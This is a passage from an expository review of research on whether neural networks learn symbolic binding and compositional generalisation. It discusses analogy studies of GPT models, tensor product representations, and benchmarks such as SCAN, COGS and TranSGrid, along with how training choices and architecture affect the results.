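The presence of such mechanisms does not settle whether large models are reliable at abstract reasoning, and most of the debate on that question has been about analogies. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, matched or outperformed people on most of the analogy problems in their study. One type used letter strings. For example, if "i j k" becomes "i j l", then "w x y" should become "w x z".

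Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that the models relied on familiar material. In 2024 they gave people and GPT models altered versions of the problems. Some used an alphabet in a new order, which the prompt listed, so that the letter after "k" might be "q". People did about as well as before on the simpler problems, while the models got much worse. In analogies between stories, the order of the answers also affected the models' choices but not people's. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' success did not reflect the general ability that people have.

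Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the shuffled alphabet also tests counting, which language models of that time did badly. To find the letter two places after "k" in an unfamiliar list, a solver has to keep count of positions. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it could solve the altered problems too.

The reply makes the failures weaker evidence that the models lacked abstraction, because they could have understood the analogy and failed at counting. But it relies on an ordinary computer program for part of the work, so it does not show that the network could have solved the problems alone. Altered alphabets mainly test whether a model can compute the relation "comes after" in an unfamiliar order, which requires more than binding. Yang and colleagues' circuit does not settle the matter either, because their letter strings used the normal alphabet. OpenAI has since replaced both GPT-3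 and GPT-4 several times, so these scores do not describe current models.

### Whether learned binding counts as symbolic

Yang and colleagues identify symbol processing by two properties, indirection and variables that do not change with their contents. Because they find both in Llama's attention heads, they argue that each side of the old dispute over symbols was partly right. In their view, networks do not need symbols from the start, but they acquire human-like abstraction only by developing their own.

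The evidence does not justify the word "only". Disabling the heads shows that Llama needs them, but when Li and Webb trained networks on few tokens, the networks at first solved new ABA and ABB problems without any general code for the rule. A network can therefore succeed on some tests without symbols, at least when its training has covered most of the possible examples.

The broadest evidence in favour of symbols comes from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They started from a formula that Paul Smolensky, one of the four researchers, proposed in 1990 for storing symbolic structures in vectors. Simply adding the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" gives the same total as for "dogs chase cats". Smolensky's formula avoids this by first combining each word, or filler, with a vector for its role, such as subject or object:

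representation = W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

Here f_i is the vector for a filler, r_i is the vector for its role, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. W and b transform the sum of these products to fit the network. For example, if the letters A and C are 1 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), then without W and b, CA becomes (3, 1) and AC becomes (1, 3).

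McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the internal vectors of trained networks, then replaced the vectors with the formula's output. The networks' behaviour changed little or not at all, both in small MLPs, recurrent networks and Transformers and in seven large language models. They could edit a model's vectors so that it treated "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" as if the lawyer were the clever one. A formula fitted only to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject still worked for sentences in which it was, so the networks seem to combine words and roles in a regular way.

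Griffiths and colleagues, including McCoy and Webb, are more cautious. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the steps it uses to solve it. A symbolic system such as logic or grammar can describe the problem correctly even if the steps are not symbolic. They argue that people's ability to combine ideas and produce new ones no longer counts as evidence for symbolic steps in the mind, because neural networks now do the same. Deciding whether a network's steps are symbolic would require a better understanding of its mechanisms and an agreed standard for when one system implements another. They accept that circuits like Yang and colleagues' can be read as symbol processing, but note that known circuits often stop working when the wording of a problem changes slightly.

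*Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, by Atticus Geiger and three colleagues, challenges the need for symbols more directly. They trained ordinary networks with no symbolic components to recognise when two items are the same and to continue ABA sequences, and the networks generalised to new items. Networks trained only on simple sameness could also judge whether two pairs had the same relation, which some researchers had considered a mark of symbolic thought. Geiger and his colleagues concluded that essential parts of symbolic reasoning can come from non-symbolic learning. This conflicts with Yang and colleagues' claim less than it seems to, because "non-symbolic" here describes the architecture and training, while Yang and colleagues' claim is about what a network contains after training.

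Niu et al. (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, conclude that when networks learn from examples in a prompt, they learn more than memorised answers, but doubt that the result is a symbolic algorithm. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, explains how attention could fall short. An ideal symbolic system returns exactly one filler when it looks up a role. Attention returns a weighted mixture, so it behaves like this lookup only if the vectors for different roles are nearly at right angles and the weights fall almost entirely on one item. Otherwise the fillers blend together, and the model mixes up its variables.

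The Transformer's design does not make this leakage unavoidable. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky et al., 2025) introduces a programming language for symbol processing and a way to turn its programs into a kind of Transformer. The language can in principle express any computation, but Smolensky and colleagues note that this does not show what such networks can learn.

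The findings from trained models fit Dhayalkar's description better than they fit an exact symbolic system. Llama's variables retain some information about their tokens, and binding by position becomes less precise in the middle of long passages. Yang and colleagues first wrote that the model probably implements an approximate version of the circuit, but they left the question open in the later version of their paper. They add that people's reasoning also depends on its content, as psychologists have found since the 1960s. If approximate symbols are enough for people, it is too strict to require exact ones of networks.

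### What the models started with and how much they read

Whatever we call the mechanism, it shows that a standard Transformer can learn to bind without a separate memory for symbols. Architecture may still matter, though. Yang and colleagues point out that a Transformer already compares items by dot product and separates the keys used for matching from the values it retrieves. It also keeps a separate vector for every token, much as ESBN's memory keeps a separate row for every image, and binding IDs rely on these separate vectors.

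The amount of data is a bigger difference. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a person learns language from roughly 10 million to 100 million words, whereas large language models train on trillions of tokens. Much of that text, such as computer code and mathematics, is the product of symbolic systems. Yang and colleagues examined only finished models, so their results do not show how much text the models needed to develop the circuit. Griffiths and colleagues say that models trained on about as much language as a child hears do not yet have strong symbolic abilities, but they leave open whether better architectures or training could close that gap.

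## Whether failures to recombine known parts come from architecture or training

The experiments so far mostly tested whether a network could apply one rule to new items. People can also combine known words and rules in new ways, even as sentences and problems get longer, which researchers call compositional generalisation. CoRelNet's trouble with withheld relations showed that good symbols do not guarantee this ability. Standard networks failed the first large tests of it badly, and many researchers blamed their architecture. Later experiments changed the data, the training procedure or the architecture separately and found a different cause for each failure.

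### SCAN and COGS

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 short commands paired with the actions that carry them out. The command "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. They trained recurrent networks, including LSTMs, on SCAN. When they split the commands into training and test sets at random, the best network got 99.8 per cent of the test commands right. Training on only 4 per cent of the commands gave about 93 per cent accuracy.

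The networks failed when the commands were divided into training and test sets in two other ways. In the "jump" test, they trained on "jump" only on its own, along with every combination of the other verbs, such as "walk twice". The best network got 1.2 per cent of the combinations with "jump" right. In the length test, the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands needed 24 to 48. The best score was 20.8 per cent.

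Lake and Baroni also tested "turn left" by including it in the training set only on its own, and the best network scored 90.3 per cent. Unlike JUMP, which the network had never produced as part of a longer sequence, the left-turn action also occurs in the answers to commands like "walk left", so the network had been trained to produce it in sequences. When Lake and Baroni added 8 combinations with "jump" to the training set, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3 per cent, and with 32 it reached 88.4 per cent. More varied data fixed most of this failure, although a person who learns a new verb would not need these examples.

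COGS, which Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, built to be closer to natural language, asks for the meaning of an English sentence in logical notation. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the answer is:

\*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)

Each number is a word's position in the sentence, counting from 0. The notation records that there was an eating event, that a hedgehog did the eating and that the cake was eaten.

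The test has 21 types of new sentence with 1,000 examples each. Most types are lexical, meaning they put a familiar word in a new place. For instance, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training and as an object in the test. Three types are structural. One uses phrases like "the cake on the plate" as subjects, when training sentences contain them only as objects. The other two nest clauses or phrases three to twelve deep, while training nests them at most two deep, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced".

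Kim and Linzen trained a Transformer and two kinds of LSTM on 24,155 examples. All three scored 96 to 99 per cent on new sentences of familiar types, but 16 to 35 per cent on sentences of 21 new types. Structural types were harder than lexical ones. Kim and Linzen concluded that better results would require a stronger structural bias than either architecture has.

### What the training recipe explained

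A year later, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, raised the Transformer's COGS score from 35 to 81 per cent without any such bias. The most important change was longer training. Kim and Linzen had used early stopping, which ends training when performance on held-out sentences of the familiar kinds stops improving. The Transformer learns those sentences quickly, but its accuracy on the new types keeps rising long afterwards. When Csordás and colleagues turned off early stopping in the original code and changed nothing else, the score rose to 65 per cent.

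Other settings that seem minor also mattered, such as how large the Transformer's position vectors are relative to its word vectors. Three ways of scaling them gave 62, 78 and 80 per cent on unfamiliar sentences in COGS, but all three gave 100 per cent on familiar ones. Testing only on familiar sentences therefore cannot show which settings generalize better. In the original setup, changing the random starting values could cut the score to 2.5 per cent.

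Csordás and colleagues also made two small changes to the architecture. They replaced absolute positions with relative ones and used the same weights in every layer, a design known as a Universal Transformer. When a task requires several operations in sequence, an ordinary Transformer has to learn each operation again in every layer that might need it, which sharing weights avoids. The table gives accuracy in per cent. PCFG consists of list-editing commands, such as reversing or copying a list, and CFQ consists of questions to translate into database queries.

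| Test | Earlier Transformer | Best of Csordás and colleagues | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | 35 | 81 | Longer training, scaling and other settings |
| PCFG, new combinations | 72 | 96 | Longer training (87 alone), then both architectural changes |
| PCFG, longer sequences | 50 | 85 | Longer training (65 alone), then both architectural changes |
| SCAN, at most 26 actions in training | 0 | 100 | Both architectural changes |
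| CFQ, very different combinations | 19 | 20 | Nothing helped |

The SCAN result shows that relative positions help a model learn when to end its answer. A model with only absolute positions learns that answers never go past a certain position, while one with relative positions can learn to stop after carrying out the last instruction. But relative positions did not solve Lake and Baroni's original length test, in which training answers have at most 22 actions. The best model scored 20 per cent. The 22-action limit also removes some combinations of instructions from training altogether, and these make up 80 per cent of the test.

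The scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because most of these benchmarks have no separate set of new combinations for choosing settings, and Csordás and colleagues studied the effects of their settings on the test set itself. They warn about this and ask for benchmarks with a second held-out set. The gain from turning off early stopping is less likely to be inflated in this way, because it came from one change to someone else's code.

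### Networks with symbolic parts

Csordás and colleagues compared only Transformers, but other researchers had tried SCAN with networks closer to the symbolic tradition. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a recurrent network that did much better than other recurrent networks on the "jump" test. It separates syntax from semantics much as ESBN separates rules from images, though this separation is not a memory for binding symbols to items. Hybrids with hand-designed symbolic components reached 100 per cent on SCAN. According to Csordás and colleagues, such hybrids were the only systems in 2021 that could fully handle longer sequences.

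These systems are the best evidence that built-in structure can fix failures to recombine known parts. That evidence is weakened because their designers fitted them to SCAN, and methods inspired by SCAN brought limited gains on other benchmarks. A component that carries out "twice" and "after" already contains part of the answer. ESBN's memory contains no rules, so it does not have this problem, but neither Kim and Linzen nor Csordás and colleagues tested a network like ESBN.

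### Training on changing grammars

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, returned to the problem with a standard Transformer and a different kind of training. They first tested 25 people, who studied 14 instructions in an invented language and then carried out new ones. In this language, "dax" might stand for a red circle and "fep" for repeating the previous item three times, so that "dax fep" means three red circles. The participants' answers were exactly right 80.7 per cent of the time, and 72.5 per cent when the answer was longer than any they had studied.

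The Transformer had about 1.4 million parameters. It trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar, and received the study examples and the new instruction together as input. Because a word could name a colour in one episode and an operation in the next, memorising its meaning did not help. The network had to learn to infer each word's meaning from the examples and then use it, which amounts to learned binding. Chen and colleagues' changing word vectors had a similar effect.

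Lake and Baroni tested the network with its weights frozen, on a grammar that had not occurred in training. The best of ten training runs got every answer right when it gave its most likely response. When it sampled responses according to their probabilities, it was right 82.4 per cent of the time, and 77.8 per cent on longer answers. These figures are close to the human ones partly because Lake and Baroni mixed typical human mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people make them. Those mistakes do not account for the network's ability to work out a new grammar from 14 examples.

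They then applied the idea to SCAN and COGS by repeatedly swapping the meanings of words of the same type, so that "jump" might mean "walk" in one episode. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after this training and after ordinary training of the same Transformer architecture.

| Test | Ordinary training | Changing word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 0.7 | 99.8 |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.9 | 99.96 |
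| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0 | 99.9 |
| COGS, lexical types | 93.9 | 99.1 |

This is the clearest case of a change in training repairing a failure that looked architectural. However, the new training data also supplied some outside knowledge. To swap the meanings of words of the same type, someone has to know which words belong together. The network lacked this information, and it failed on "jump" because it did not treat "jump" as a word like "walk".

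The method did not help with longer answers in SCAN or with the three structural types in COGS, on which it scored 0 per cent. The COGS figures suggest that these types were also the main remaining failures after Csordás and colleagues' improvements. A Transformer that scored 93.9 per cent on the 18 lexical types and 0 per cent on the three structural types would score 80.5 per cent overall, close to their 81 per cent.

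Yet the network had handled longer answers in the invented language, where its training episodes had included practice with them. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes and fails otherwise. Their conclusion is close to Marcus's point about the training space, except that the space now consists of whole grammars instead of single strings. Lake and Baroni also note that their network cannot produce a symbol it has never produced before, the weakness that Lazić and colleagues studied in other Transformers.

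### When the test itself is part of the problem

The structural failures in COGS may come partly from its notation. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of the required output format that strongly affect scores, and argues that they undermine COGS as a test of whether a model understands meaning. For example, COGS numbers its variables by position, so the answer for a sentence nested twelve deep probably needs larger numbers than any in the training answers. A model could understand such a sentence and still be unable to write the answer.

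The lexical types, by contrast, may be easier than they look. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) observes that they amount to learning to fill fixed templates. That makes them similar to the template tasks of Boix-Adserà and colleagues, which Transformers can learn from varied data. Success on the lexical types does not show that a model can build new sentence structures.

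### More tasks and larger networks

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, asked whether ordinary networks would learn to recombine parts if given only more data and more units. It is hard to control which combinations appear in language training data, so they used artificial tasks. They built each task from a set of modules, which were tables of connection weights. They chose a few modules, scaled each one, and added them up to get the weights of a small network. The learner had to predict that network's output from a description of the task and an input. The modules could be combined into so many tasks that the learner could train on only a fraction of them.

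The main learners, MLPs, succeeded on tasks withheld from training once they had trained on enough tasks, and the number needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. When tasks combined up to three of 16 modules, the MLPs' predictions accounted for 95 to 100 per cent of the variation in the right answers. This held whether the task description listed the modules, expressed them in words, scrambled them or consisted only of examples.

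Larger networks did better when they had enough data. Li and Webb's larger Transformer memorised its examples at first, but its 50-token vocabulary meant there were few to memorise. Redhardt and colleagues proved that an MLP can approximate all the tasks with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. As the number of possible tasks grows, this general solution needs far fewer units than storing every task separately. The proof doesn't show that training will find this solution.

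In these MLPs, as in other networks that generalise, a linear decoder could identify from internal activity which modules a task contained. The more accurate the decoder was, the better the network did on new tasks. In networks that failed to generalise, the deeper layers had lost this information even when the input included it explicitly. The decoding result is similar to McCoy and colleagues' evidence that trained networks store fillers and roles in a regular way.

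### Gaps that more data cannot fill

The same experiments show when scaling fails. The network could not learn a module that never appeared in training. If the modules formed two groups that never appeared together, it failed on tasks that mixed them. This happens because two different sets of modules can produce exactly the same training examples, so the data do not determine the answer. Making a few modules rare also hurt performance, but making a few especially common did not.

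An architecture with the right structure built in still has this limit. Earlier work that Redhardt and colleagues cite found that a learner whose architecture already combined modules in the same way as the tasks still needed training tasks that linked all the modules. SCAN's "jump" test has a similar gap, because "jump" never appears with any other word in training. A learner that applies "twice" to "jump" is relying on its inductive bias, since a rule that made "jump" an exception would fit the training commands equally well. Architecture can supply this bias, and so can earlier training, as Lake and Baroni showed.

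Transformers required fewer training tasks than MLPs, and Redhardt and colleagues conclude that built-in assumptions matter for data efficiency even if they are not necessary for generalisation. This is also the third position's claim about binding, but the transformers here used ordinary attention, and the study did not test a symbol-binding network.

Experiments on existing models support the distinction between more training and more varied training. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues that tested pretrained language models of different sizes on translating sentences into formal notation. With further training on the task, larger models generalised no better than smaller ones, and sometimes worse. Larger models were better at learning from examples in the prompt, but still did worse than smaller models given further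 training. In these tests, increasing model size alone did not make up for what was missing from the training set. In experiments with images, Uselis and colleagues found that accuracy on new combinations improved when each attribute could take more values, even with the total number of images fixed.

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that worked examples taught the language model Qwen3-8B to combine some basic operations, but not to combine operations in general. The model solved none of the problems without worked examples of two operations combined, about 18 per cent with 100 examples and 33.6 per cent with 250. These figures are generous because they count a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded. The model solved 60 per cent of the problems when the outer operation was "downscale" and none when it was "crop".

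### Rules that interfere with one another

In SCAN, the meaning of "jump twice and walk" is the meaning of its parts in order, and no part changes the effect of another. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, argue that such benchmarks are too easy for this reason and because the command spells out what to do. Their task, TranSGrid, removes both simplifications. The model receives two 6 × 6 boards of digits and has to find a sequence of actions that turns the first into the second. An action may shift a row or column, swap two neighbouring rows or columns, or rotate a 2 × 2 block. Any sequence that works counts as correct.

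Because actions overlap, a later one can undo part of an earlier one. Qi and colleagues built many of their test problems from twelve routines of three to five actions that mostly cancel out, leaving only a few cells moved. The two boards therefore differ slightly, and a solver has to infer that several large changes produced the difference.

They trained seven standard Transformers on 30 million problems that needed one to nine actions, then tested them on 4,800 ordinary new problems and 4,800 TranSGrid problems. Problems in both test sets needed one to twelve actions. The table shows the percentage solved by three of the models, with one answer per problem. The last two columns are for easier versions of TranSGrid.

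| Parameters | Ordinary new problems | TranSGrid | Actions on separate parts of the board | All but the last action given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 25.8 | 16.1 | 23.2 | 32.7 |
| 7 million | 61.9 | 26.8 | 70.8 | 45.2 |
| 88 million | 79.6 | 55.3 | 78.4 | 65.3 |

Problem length does not explain the gap, which remains on problems of nine actions or fewer, the range the models trained on. Only 10.8 per cent of the problems that combine two of the cancelling routines are longer than the training problems, yet every model solved fewer than 40 per cent of the problems that combine two routines. Larger models did better, but even the largest solved only 15.8 per cent of the problems with nine to twelve actions.

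The version with separate actions is good evidence that interference causes much of the trouble. It keeps the same starting boards and number of actions, and the largest model solves almost as many of its problems as of the ordinary ones. The evidence about spelling out the actions is weaker. Qi and colleagues write that performance in that version also returns to roughly the ordinary level, but the largest model does so only when a problem counts as solved if any of eight answers is correct (78.4 against 80.2 per cent). With a single answer, it remains 14 points behind. Giving the model all but one action also leaves it much less to produce, though it still has to keep track of the board.

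No method has yet fixed this failure, and the experiments do not show whether the architecture or the training data causes it. Qi and colleagues varied the Transformer's size and how it encoded the boards, but trained every model on the same problems. A training set with many more cancelling routines might close the gap, as varied data did on other tasks.

They did not test a network with built-in binding either. Every action only moves digits, so swapping all the 3s and 8s on both boards leaves the solution unchanged. TranSGrid is therefore purely relational, and an Abstractor or a similar network might learn it from less data. It would still have to find the sequence of actions, and binding alone is not enough for that.

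### Longer chains of relations

Another possible architectural limit is depth. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if it needs a layer or more for each step of a chain, it will run out on long chains. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) studies this with stories about families. In one story, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The model has to combine two relations in this story and up to 15 in others. The answer is always a single token, so the model cannot write out intermediate steps.

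Curth and colleagues found some evidence that models use more of their layers on harder problems, contrary to earlier studies. They converted the activity at each layer into a prediction, as if it were the last layer. In some of the larger pretrained models, the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier for a short story than for a long one. Most of the smaller models showed little difference and also answered poorly. In a separate test, the researchers changed one relation in a story and traced where its effect travelled. Models generally combined information over more layers when the chain of relations was longer.

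In the more informative experiment, Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models further on 1,000 stories with two to ten relations, then tested them on chains of 11 to 15. They replaced the names with labels such as "Person3" so that the models could not memorise families. Using the same data, they compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, with LoRA, which here adjusts only a small correction to the attention matrices.

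Both LoRA and full fine-tuning produced models that could solve new stories of the lengths in training. On longer stories, the LoRA models kept their accuracy while the fully fine-tuned models got worse, although the architecture was the same. The fully fine-tuned models had learned to spread the work across more of their layers, and Curth and colleagues suggest that this left them no spare layers for longer stories. If so, using depth adaptively within the training range can make a model generalise worse beyond it.

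The LoRA models may have succeeded partly through shortcuts. The stories cover only three generations, so a long chain has to include many siblings, and adding a sibling usually leaves the answer unchanged. The longer stories may also contain other shortcuts. The difference between the two methods is more reliable, because both were tested on the same stories. It indicates that this failure comes from the training recipe, at least for chains of up to 15 relations. Curth and colleagues did not test a network with built-in binding. Such chains would be a demanding test for one, because a network that works through them in order has to bind each intermediate result to a person before it can apply the next relation.
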